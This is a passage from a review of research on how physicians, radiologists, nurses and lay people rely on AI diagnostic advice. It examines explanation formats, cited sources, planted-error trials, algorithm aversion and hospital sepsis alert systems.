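Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Advice raised this by 21.5 points on average. The gain was largest with the prediction alone, at 25.8 points, and smallest with written reasons, at 17.7. The difference of 8.1 points could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with written reasons to 4.4 points better. Wrong advice had almost no effect on accuracy in any format.

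Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose. They were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so bad advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points. Replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis did not reduce their accuracy. Their caution may have prevented some mistakes, but it also kept them from using much of the good advice. Even with AI, their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time. The right answer was among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, so they often seem to have added the AI's suggestion lower on the list.

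Physicians did benefit from the text in one way, because their confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had written reasons (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). However, the text didn't make them more accurate than the other formats did.

### Who defers, and what happens when advice comes first

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the study, Xu suggests that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas novices may treat it as part of the evidence.

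The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. Deferential lay people had been less accurate on their own than other lay people (65.8% against 72.5%), and the gap among physicians was 19 points. This suggests that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. However, the definition creates part of the gap, because people who do well alone are likely to be right on at least one case that the AI gets wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a three-in-four chance of missing all two or three cases that the AI misdiagnosed, and so of being counted as deferential. The same problem affects the comparison with students if they were less accurate alone.

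The experiments also varied when participants saw the advice. Half gave their own answer first. The other half saw the photograph and the advice together, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for both lay people and physicians. The share of lay people who were deferential averaged 8.4 percentage points higher when they saw the advice first, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. For physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, among those given written reasons, but this was a difference of only about four people because the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups.

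Advice that comes first may have more influence, whether it is right or wrong. That would explain why deference rose but final accuracy didn't change. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little if they came later. Asking for the clinician's answer first therefore involves the same trade-off as other forms of cognitive forcing.

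### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues tested the chain-of-thought format on 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The same model, GPT-4, produced both the diagnosis and the explanation, unlike in Xu and colleagues' study. A control group had no AI, and the other three groups each saw a different format.

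| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points | −1.8 to +11.8 |
| Five ranked diagnoses with brief reasons | 30 | 65% (first in list) | +2.5 | −4.0 to +9.0 |
| Chain-of-thought explanation | 23 | 80% | +12.2 | +5.3 to +19.2 |

Radiologists who saw a chain of thought were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a short answer (interval 0.3 to 14.2). The short answers sometimes included a brief rationale and averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the chains of thought.

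Part of the gain came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, and it got one more of the 20 cases right than it did with the short answer. If radiologists follow correct advice 90% of the time and would otherwise have missed that case, the extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point gain.

Spitzer and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right in each case. The chain-of-thought group's odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times those of the short-answer group. Second, they looked only at cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In these cases, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with a chain of thought, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short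 answer, and the chain of thought no longer had a significant effect. The researchers point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where AI support could make the biggest difference. Radiologists without AI got 77.6% of the remaining cases right, so these were also fairly easy.

The researchers attribute the benefit to radiologists' ability to check the reasoning and reject flawed advice. The figures for how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's give only partial support to this:

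| GPT-4's output | Short answer | Ranked list | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists shown a chain of thought gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis much less often than those shown a list, but no less often than those shown the short answer. Mistakes in the reasoning didn't put them off either, since they agreed with GPT-4's right diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong. The chain of thought seems to have helped more than the short answer because it came with more right diagnoses and made radiologists more likely to accept them. These rates are not conclusive, because they come from only a few cases, which also differ between formats.

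The poor result for the ranked list counts only indirectly against Miller's proposal to show evidence for several possible answers, because the list still ranked one diagnosis first, while Miller would leave out the recommendation. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop considering anything outside it. Radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful. None of the groups was as accurate as GPT-4 alone.

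### Answers with cited sources

A system can also show where an answer comes from. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study used CORA, a system of this kind that searched clinical guidelines and a textbook. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and answered again.

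Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven of the 46 physicians improved and one got worse. The averages reported earlier, just under 65% on both reliance measures, conceal a large difference according to whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| Physician's view of the citations | Own wrong answer corrected when CORA was right | Own right answer kept when CORA was wrong |
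|---|---|---|
| At least one seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians thus accepted CORA's answer more often when a citation seemed to support it, whether or not the answer was right. This was partly sensible. In the table's cases with a seemingly supportive citation, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times, compared with 50 and 25 times in the cases without one. Physicians would have done better in both groups by always accepting CORA's answer, although they couldn't have known this in practice. By rejecting answers without a seemingly supportive citation, they avoided 23 mistakes but missed 33 corrections.

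The comparison isn't randomised, because Chanda and colleagues grouped decisions by the physicians' own ratings of citation support, which the physicians gave after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was unsure of her answer may have read the passage generously and then changed her mind, while one who was certain CORA was wrong may have read it strictly and kept her answer. In both cases, her existing opinion could explain both the rating and the final decision. Physicians were told to rate support independently of whether they thought the answer was right, but people may not be able to separate the two. The questions also differed, and a wrong answer that matches a textbook passage may be harder to reject for other reasons. The two groups of wrong answers contained only 23 and 25 decisions.

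To separate these causes, researchers would have to show different physicians the same wrong answer with passages that seem to support it, irrelevant passages or no passages. Chanda and colleagues recommend a similar experiment. Their study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations and no group that only looked at the question a second time, so it can't show how much of the 11.8-point improvement came from the sources.

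A citation can seem to support a wrong answer when the cited passage concerns the right disease and drug but leaves out the fact that would settle the question. Readers who check only whether the passage is on topic will find it reassuring. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which citations raised people's stated trust in a language model's answers even when they were chosen at random.

The physicians in this study had to rate every passage, so they probably paid more attention to the sources than most users would. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites studies in which explanations and source links reduced overreliance, although few people inspected the evidence. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) report in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that when people see a Google AI Overview, a summary at the top of search results, fewer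 than 1% click through to check it.

### Chatbots with planted errors

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong advice more directly by adding errors to it. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

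Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

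Wrong advice still misled some physicians despite their training. The training may have helped, but the study had no untrained group to test this. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice, as in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a standard test. For each recommendation, they were shown an accuracy rating and a traffic light, based on ratings by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6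 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging because the traffic light addresses whether the answer is right rather than giving reasons for it. But the physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The researchers also added the errors to ChatGPT's output deliberately. Other language models may be better at spotting these errors than ones ChatGPT makes itself, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. The light could then be green for a wrong answer, and a physician might be even less likely to question it.

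### Possible reasons for the conflict

Expertise, the most obvious explanation for why text misled lay people but seemed to help radiologists, fits few results other than the difference between physicians and medical students in Xu and colleagues' study. The primary care physicians were hardly experts at diagnosing the four skin conditions, which they could barely do on their own, yet wrong advice had little measurable effect on them. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were working in their own field, but they still abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

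The kind of task may matter more. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested written explanations on two tasks outside medicine. In one, 27 people worked out the missing panel in visual patterns, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

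A second experiment with puzzles had five groups of 20 people. When the AI was wrong, those who saw written reasons rejected its answer and chose the right one only 16.2% of the time. This was the lowest rate of any group with AI, though the differences between groups weren't quite statistically significant.

The other task used logic questions like those in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, with 20 people per group and an AI that was right 60% of the time:

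| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| … with probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| … with an expert's written reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| … with a language model's written reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the logic questions, the language model's explanations helped people accept more right answers and recover from more wrong ones, so the gain can't have come from persuasion alone. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. All the evidence in a logic question is on the page, and a reader can test each step of an argument against it. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to match a verbal description to the shapes, which may be no easier than solving the puzzle. Even on the logic questions,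 though, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues didn't vary how easy the reasons were to check, so this is an interpretation. The two tasks also used different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzle explanations and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions, and the stronger model may have written more useful reasons.

Medical cases lie somewhere between these two tasks. A radiologist can check whether a rationale matches the description and the scan, but the same findings may fit several diagnoses. The asymmetry mentioned in the text about the mole was easy to see, but confirming it didn't distinguish a melanoma from a benign mole. Likewise, a cited passage can be genuine and on topic without settling the question. A check can reduce overreliance only if its result depends on whether the diagnosis is right.

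The source of the rationale may also matter. The prompt gave GPT-4V a diagnosis to justify and asked only for criteria it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have made the text sound more confident. A model that reasons its way to its own answer might include contrary evidence that reveals a mistake, although Spitzer and colleagues' figures show no sign that this helped radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. No study has compared a model justifying a supplied diagnosis with one reaching its own on the same cases. On the logic questions, the language model's reasons worked better than an expert's, so human explanations are not always better.

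Lack and colleagues argue that developers should stop showing users a model's stated reasons. They say that step-by-step text makes a system look like a reasoning mind, and that people may then defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't claim that such text always increases deference. The results for lay people judging moles support their concern, but the results for logic questions are a clear counterexample. Sánchez notes that none of the studies in his review directly tested whether fluent language worsens automation bias. Xu and colleagues' comparison comes close to such a test for lay people, because the predictions were equally accurate in every format, but it doesn't settle the question for physicians.

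### Older models in recent studies

Several of these studies used models that were already dated when the results appeared. The written reasons for skin photographs came from GPT-4V, the radiology advice from GPT-4, and the first set of planted errors from altered ChatGPT-4o output. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which Chanda and colleagues chose because a clinic could run it on its own computers. With GPT-5 instead, CORA correctly answered 93.0% of the questions in a larger benchmark, and stronger models have since appeared.

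If lay people responded to right and wrong advice as they did in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but the AI were right 95% of the time, written reasons would raise their accuracy by about 11.7 points and a bare prediction by about 7.4. Written reasons would then be better on average, even though each AI mistake would do more harm when it came with reasons. But people may respond differently to a stronger model, because its remaining errors will probably involve harder cases and its reasons for them may be more convincing.

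## Surveys, interviews and experiments on clinicians who underuse good advice

When a decision support system is usually right, clinicians may make more errors by rejecting its correct advice than by following its incorrect advice. The primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment came close to this pattern.

Explanations may not be what changes clinicians' decisions, even though clinicians ask for them and developers often hope they will make clinicians more willing to accept good advice.

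### What clinicians say they want

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The six from intensive care imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they hadn't been worried about. The four from the emergency department imagined a patient who looked well but whom the software had ranked as high-risk.

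All ten clinicians wanted to know which clinically relevant measurements a model used, so that they could compare its prediction with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed, and justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They would tolerate a model that was sometimes wrong if they knew why, for example because it lacked part of the patient's history. Some suggested showing a prediction only when the model was very certain, because they already had too many alarms. Examples of similar patients had little appeal in departments where time is short. Whether they kept using a tool would depend largely on how often it was right about their own patients.

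Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. The researchers showed participants cases in which a model had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate, along with the top three factors from each of two explanation methods. In one case, only one of the methods listed the vital sign that had triggered the alarm. The disagreement didn't trouble participants much, because they would examine the patient either way. One senior nurse said they would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great".

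Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new or the clinician is inexperienced, and matter less once the tool has proved reliable. This is plausible but mostly a forecast, because none of the participants had used AI-based decision support and so none could describe how their trust in it had developed. Eleven had used only decision support without AI, and the other three had used no computerised decision support. All the predictions they saw were also right, so the interviews can't show whether clinicians would notice a conflict between two explanations when an alert is wrong, which might be a useful warning.

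Interviews are good at finding reasons and obstacles. They can show that a label is confusing, that an explanation takes too long to read, or that clinicians would use it for something the designer hadn't considered. One junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that decision support tools become "bargaining chips" between colleagues, because people trust a printed figure over someone's intuition. An experiment in which each doctor works alone would not reveal this. But an interview can't measure how an explanation affects decisions, because nobody decides the same kind of case with and without one. Asking doctors which format they prefer is a poor substitute for measuring its effect, since Kayser and colleagues' doctors did not prefer the format that helped them most.

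### Explanations and stated trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed ten studies published by March 2023. In five, explanations raised clinicians' trust. In two, they could raise or lower it depending on factors such as the form of the explanation. Two found no significant effect, and one was inconclusive.

The count makes the evidence look more uniform than it is. The largest study surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were also more willing to trust and use it. Physicians who already like AI may give high ratings on every question, so this doesn't show that explanations increased their trust. In another of the five, about 70% of the pathologists surveyed said explanations had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. The study that reached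 no conclusion had two participants. Rosenbacke rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten.

One of the two studies with mixed results also looked at reliance. Its 41 physicians and pharmacists were more inclined to accept chemotherapy recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations. In earlier interviews, the same research team found that clinicians skipped explanations that seemed redundant, complicated or slow, or searched explanations for confirmation of what they already thought.

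More recent studies are just as divided. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 53 studies dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Thirty-eight reported that these features made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate, while 22 found that some formats added mental effort or encouraged overreliance. The groups overlap because a study could report benefit from one format and harm from another.

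### Radiologists with a more accurate model

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared what radiologists thought of an AI with how much they used it. They had 227 radiologists read past patients' chest X-rays and estimate the probability of each finding. Depending on the case, the radiologists also saw predictions from CheXpert, an image classifier published in 2019, the patient's clinical history, or both. CheXpert used only the X-ray and gave probabilities without explanations. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer.

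CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to its own, but on average their accuracy didn't improve. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Distrust doesn't seem to explain why the predictions didn't help, because only 16% said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate and 13% that it was unlikely to help in practice.

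To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines the two opinions:

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from her own reading)

The odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how many times more likely its output would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. Someone who combined the two opinions correctly would have b = d = 1. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight and their own reading nearly full weight.

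Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% chance of being present, and the AI's output is eight times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, she should raise her estimate to 67%. With the estimated weights, she would raise it only to 34%.

But giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain why its predictions didn't help. A radiologist who adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, should still do better than one who doesn't adjust it. In the best-fitting model, radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray.

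For example, suppose 10% of patients have a particular finding. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60%. The AI analyses the same shadow and puts it at 30%. This is a lower estimate from evidence she has already counted, so she should probably lower her own. But 30% is three times the usual rate, so if she treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, it counts in favour of the finding. With the estimated weights, she would go up to about 67%. Similarly, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' estimates on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

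Agarwal and colleagues grouped the radiologists' assessments by what would happen if someone treated the AI's prediction as independent. The average error across all assessments was about 22 percentage points.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but no further than it should | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
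| Moves the right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

The gains and losses almost exactly cancel out.

These weights describe the group rather than every radiologist, and 48% of the participants improved with the AI. The specialists' average opinion may be wrong for some patients, although the results held under several other definitions of a right answer. Agarwal and colleagues recommend sending cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, and only rarely to a radiologist who does. They note that their recommendation would change if training could correct the errors. An explanation might help correct one of them by showing a radiologist that the AI had responded to the shadow she had already seen, but no participant saw an explanation.

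### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

More dermatologists now say they use AI. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a recent international survey, 61% of respondents reported using it in practice, compared with about 15% in a 2020 survey. The samples differ, so the true increase may be smaller. A dermatologist can also use a tool every day but rarely change her mind because of it.

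Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured how often dermatologists changed their minds. The 223 participants, most of them recruited through a German professional association, rated 24 skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". They then saw an AI's rating, without an explanation, and could move the slider. The AI was right on 19 of the 24 lesions, and participants knew its overall accuracy.

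| First answer and advice | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right (1,384 cases) | 139 | 1,245 |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong (569 cases) | 487 | 82 |

The dermatologists corrected 10% of their errors when the AI was right, and kept 86% of their right answers when it was wrong. For every right answer they gave up, they left about 15 errors uncorrected despite correct advice. Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%. Accepting every recommendation would have raised it to 79%.

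The scoring somewhat overstates how much the dermatologists resisted the advice. Ratings near the middle of the slider counted as wrong, so some of the 1,245 missed corrections were cases of indecision. A dermatologist could also move towards the AI's rating but not far enough to be scored as correct. But on average participants moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating, so the advice had little influence under any scoring. The physicians who used CORA corrected far more of their errors, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to the passages CORA cited.

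Dermatologists who said they trusted the AI more corrected more of their own errors, but they also abandoned more correct answers. Trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards the advice. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and moved less towards its advice, which protected them from some of its mistakes. But they were no more accurate than less experienced colleagues before or after seeing the advice, so better judgement can't have been the reason for their caution.

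Doctors outside the specialty may trust AI advice more. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a small pilot study, general practitioners had high trust in skin-lesion results that they believed came from an AI. They probably had less specialist knowledge to check the results against.

### Nurses who doubted the advice and accepted it

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) found almost the opposite problem. The participants, who by their own account were 59 registered nurses and nine physicians, each read 21 short fictional cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The AI's advice was right in ten cases and deliberately wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it on a seven-point scale that combined trust,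 transparency and how likely they were to act on it, before learning whether it was right.

Participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones, so on average they could tell the difference to some extent. But they accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (half) and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16%). The 112 rejections include 26 cases with no recorded answer, and without those the rejection rate is 13%.

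These results are less contradictory than they seem. For a nurse reading one of the easier cases, Choudhury and colleagues' statistical model gives an average rating of about 4.8 for a right recommendation and 4.0, the middle of the scale, for a wrong one. People with neither much trust nor much distrust still had to accept or reject the recommendation, so it isn't surprising that they accepted about half the time. A hospital that collected only the ratings might conclude that its staff could spot bad advice, without learning that they still accepted much of it.

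Participants didn't give their own diagnosis first, so the study can't show how many of them the AI misled. The AI was also wrong unusually often, but the contrast with the dermatologists is still large. The dermatologists judged images in their own specialty and could return to their first answer, whereas the nurses judged someone else's diagnosis.

Choudhury and colleagues cite a study by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive-care clinicians received treatment advice from an AI. The clinicians often accepted some parts of the advice, rejected others or waited before acting, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. For example, a doctor might give the fluids a system recommends but wait to see how the patient responds before giving the drug it recommends for raising blood pressure. A study that counts only complete agreement as acceptance would record this as a rejection and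 overstate how much good advice clinicians leave unused.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have found evidence both that people avoid algorithms and that they prefer them. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who made forecasts regularly.

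The findings are compatible because they apply to different situations. People may at first prefer an algorithm to a stranger's opinion, then abandon it after watching it fail. Appreciation of algorithms is weakest when experts compare the advice with their own judgement, as clinicians using decision support mostly do.

A preference for their own judgement fits the dermatologists' behaviour better than the aversion Dietvorst and colleagues describe, which develops after people see an algorithm err. That aversion can't explain their behaviour, because they didn't learn which recommendations were wrong until they had finished all 24 cases. Choudhury and colleagues' participants received feedback after every case, so they did see their AI err. By the seventeenth case they had seen at least seven wrong recommendations, yet 53 of the 68 accepted the right one that came next. Over the whole sequence,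 trust declined in one of the two sets of cases but not in the other.

Other clinical evidence is also mixed. Strong and colleagues mention studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make errors, even though it was still performing within the expected range. Rosenbacke describes an X-ray experiment with 223 physicians that found no convincing evidence of either aversion or appreciation. The evidence therefore doesn't support describing clinicians in general as either averse or appreciative.

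### Both errors in one shift

A clinician can reject good advice and accept bad advice on the same day. Early in a shift, a doctor who is sure that a patient has indigestion might dismiss a correct AI warning about his heart. A few hours later, unsure about an unfamiliar rash, she might accept a wrong diagnosis because she has no better idea. In both cases she relies on her own confidence, which is only a rough guide to whether the advice is right. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists tended to be more confident when they were correct, which would make this habit useful up to a point. It fails when a doctor is confident but wrong, or when neither she nor the AI can diagnose the case reliably.

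The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study both underused and overused predictions from a single system, CheXpert. When CheXpert was confident that a finding was absent, seeing its prediction made them more accurate, but they didn't adjust their own estimates enough and still did worse than CheXpert alone. When CheXpert was uncertain, they let its prediction influence them and became less accurate than they were without it. Telling them to trust the AI more would have helped when it was confident but made them even less accurate when it was uncertain.

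In Küper and colleagues' study, if the dermatologists had accepted the AI's answer in another 10% of the cases where they disagreed with it, whether it was right or wrong, they would have corrected about 138 more errors and abandoned about 57 more right answers. Their overall accuracy would have risen because the AI was considerably more accurate than they were. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, the same increase would have meant accepting 68 more right recommendations and 75 more wrong ones. A campaign to raise trust can therefore improve average accuracy when the system is better than its users, but it will also lead doctors to misdiagnose some patients they would otherwise have diagnosed correctly.

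## Clinical systems observed in use

The effect of a system in a hospital depends not only on its advice but also on how often it raises an alarm, who receives the alarm and how much time that person has. Most studies of sepsis alerts in use are observational, meaning that researchers watched what hospitals did and did not randomly assign patients or staff to use the AI. AI for breast screening and colonoscopy has been tested in randomised trials.

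### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model was already running at hundreds of US hospitals when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
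| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 12% |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 5% |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the flagged patients who had sepsis. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

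Epic's sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. This measure is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without, so guessing would give 0.5. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh traces the gap to the training data. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Results from a later test, given in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, fit this account. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 63% when limited to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when limited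 to data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

An explanation that pointed to antibiotic orders would not have revealed how the developers defined onset, because they chose the definition before fitting any weights. The Michigan team found the problem by comparing the alerts with what happened to patients.

Frequent false alarms also cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alerts because so many are useless. Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that the pandemic may have made the model less accurate, and that even accurate alerts disrupt work when a hospital is short of staff. At another health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

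The bottom row of the table shows that 5% of stays without an alert still involved sepsis, compared with about 7% of all stays, so the absence of an alert should not have reassured clinicians. Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue in *MDEF-AI* that clinicians nonetheless tend to read it as an all-clear, as some mammography readers seemed to do when an AI wrongly cleared an image. They add that incident records won't show this kind of harm, because if a doctor misses sepsis after a low score, the record describes the doctor's oversight without mentioning the software. They offer no data, but if they are right, counts of reported incidents will understate misplaced reliance. Top reasons can't help in these cases either, since hospitals usually show them only with an alert.

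### Epic's second version

The boosted-tree model that Epic released in 2022 is clearly better. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. For each system, they also found the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

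| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. A nurse who changes hospitals therefore has to relearn what the same number means, and a list of top reasons for the score wouldn't tell her. The last row reflects the model's unreliable scores in the first hour when no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis that early, so the 60% overstates the share of all sepsis cases the model would catch.

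When Epic replaced the logistic regression with trees, it also addressed earlier criticisms of its methods and let each hospital adjust the model to its own patients. The improvement therefore doesn't show that a readable model must do worse.

False alarms remain common, though the measured rate depends on how researchers count them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's second version scored 0.86 when researchers judged it once per hospital stay but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. Judging each prediction separately gave about 24 false alerts for each true one. A purchasing committee is likely to see the 0.86, although the 0.62 is closer to what a nurse experiences. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

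### Sepsis Watch at Duke

An earlier alert system at Duke University Hospital had caused alarm fatigue without improving outcomes. For its next system, Sepsis Watch, the hospital built a neural network and designed the workflow around it at the same time. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report that clinical leaders treated interpretability as "low priority" and were willing to give it up for accuracy. The leaders reasoned that sepsis has many causes and that treatment is largely the same for all of them.

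That is a good reason for not needing an explanation once a patient has sepsis. Somebody still has to decide whether the alert is right, and Duke gave this job to people:

1. A nurse from the rapid response team, which handles emergencies across the hospital, watches a list of emergency patients on a tablet.
2. The nurse phones the emergency physician about every patient who meets the criteria for sepsis or whom the model rates as high-risk.
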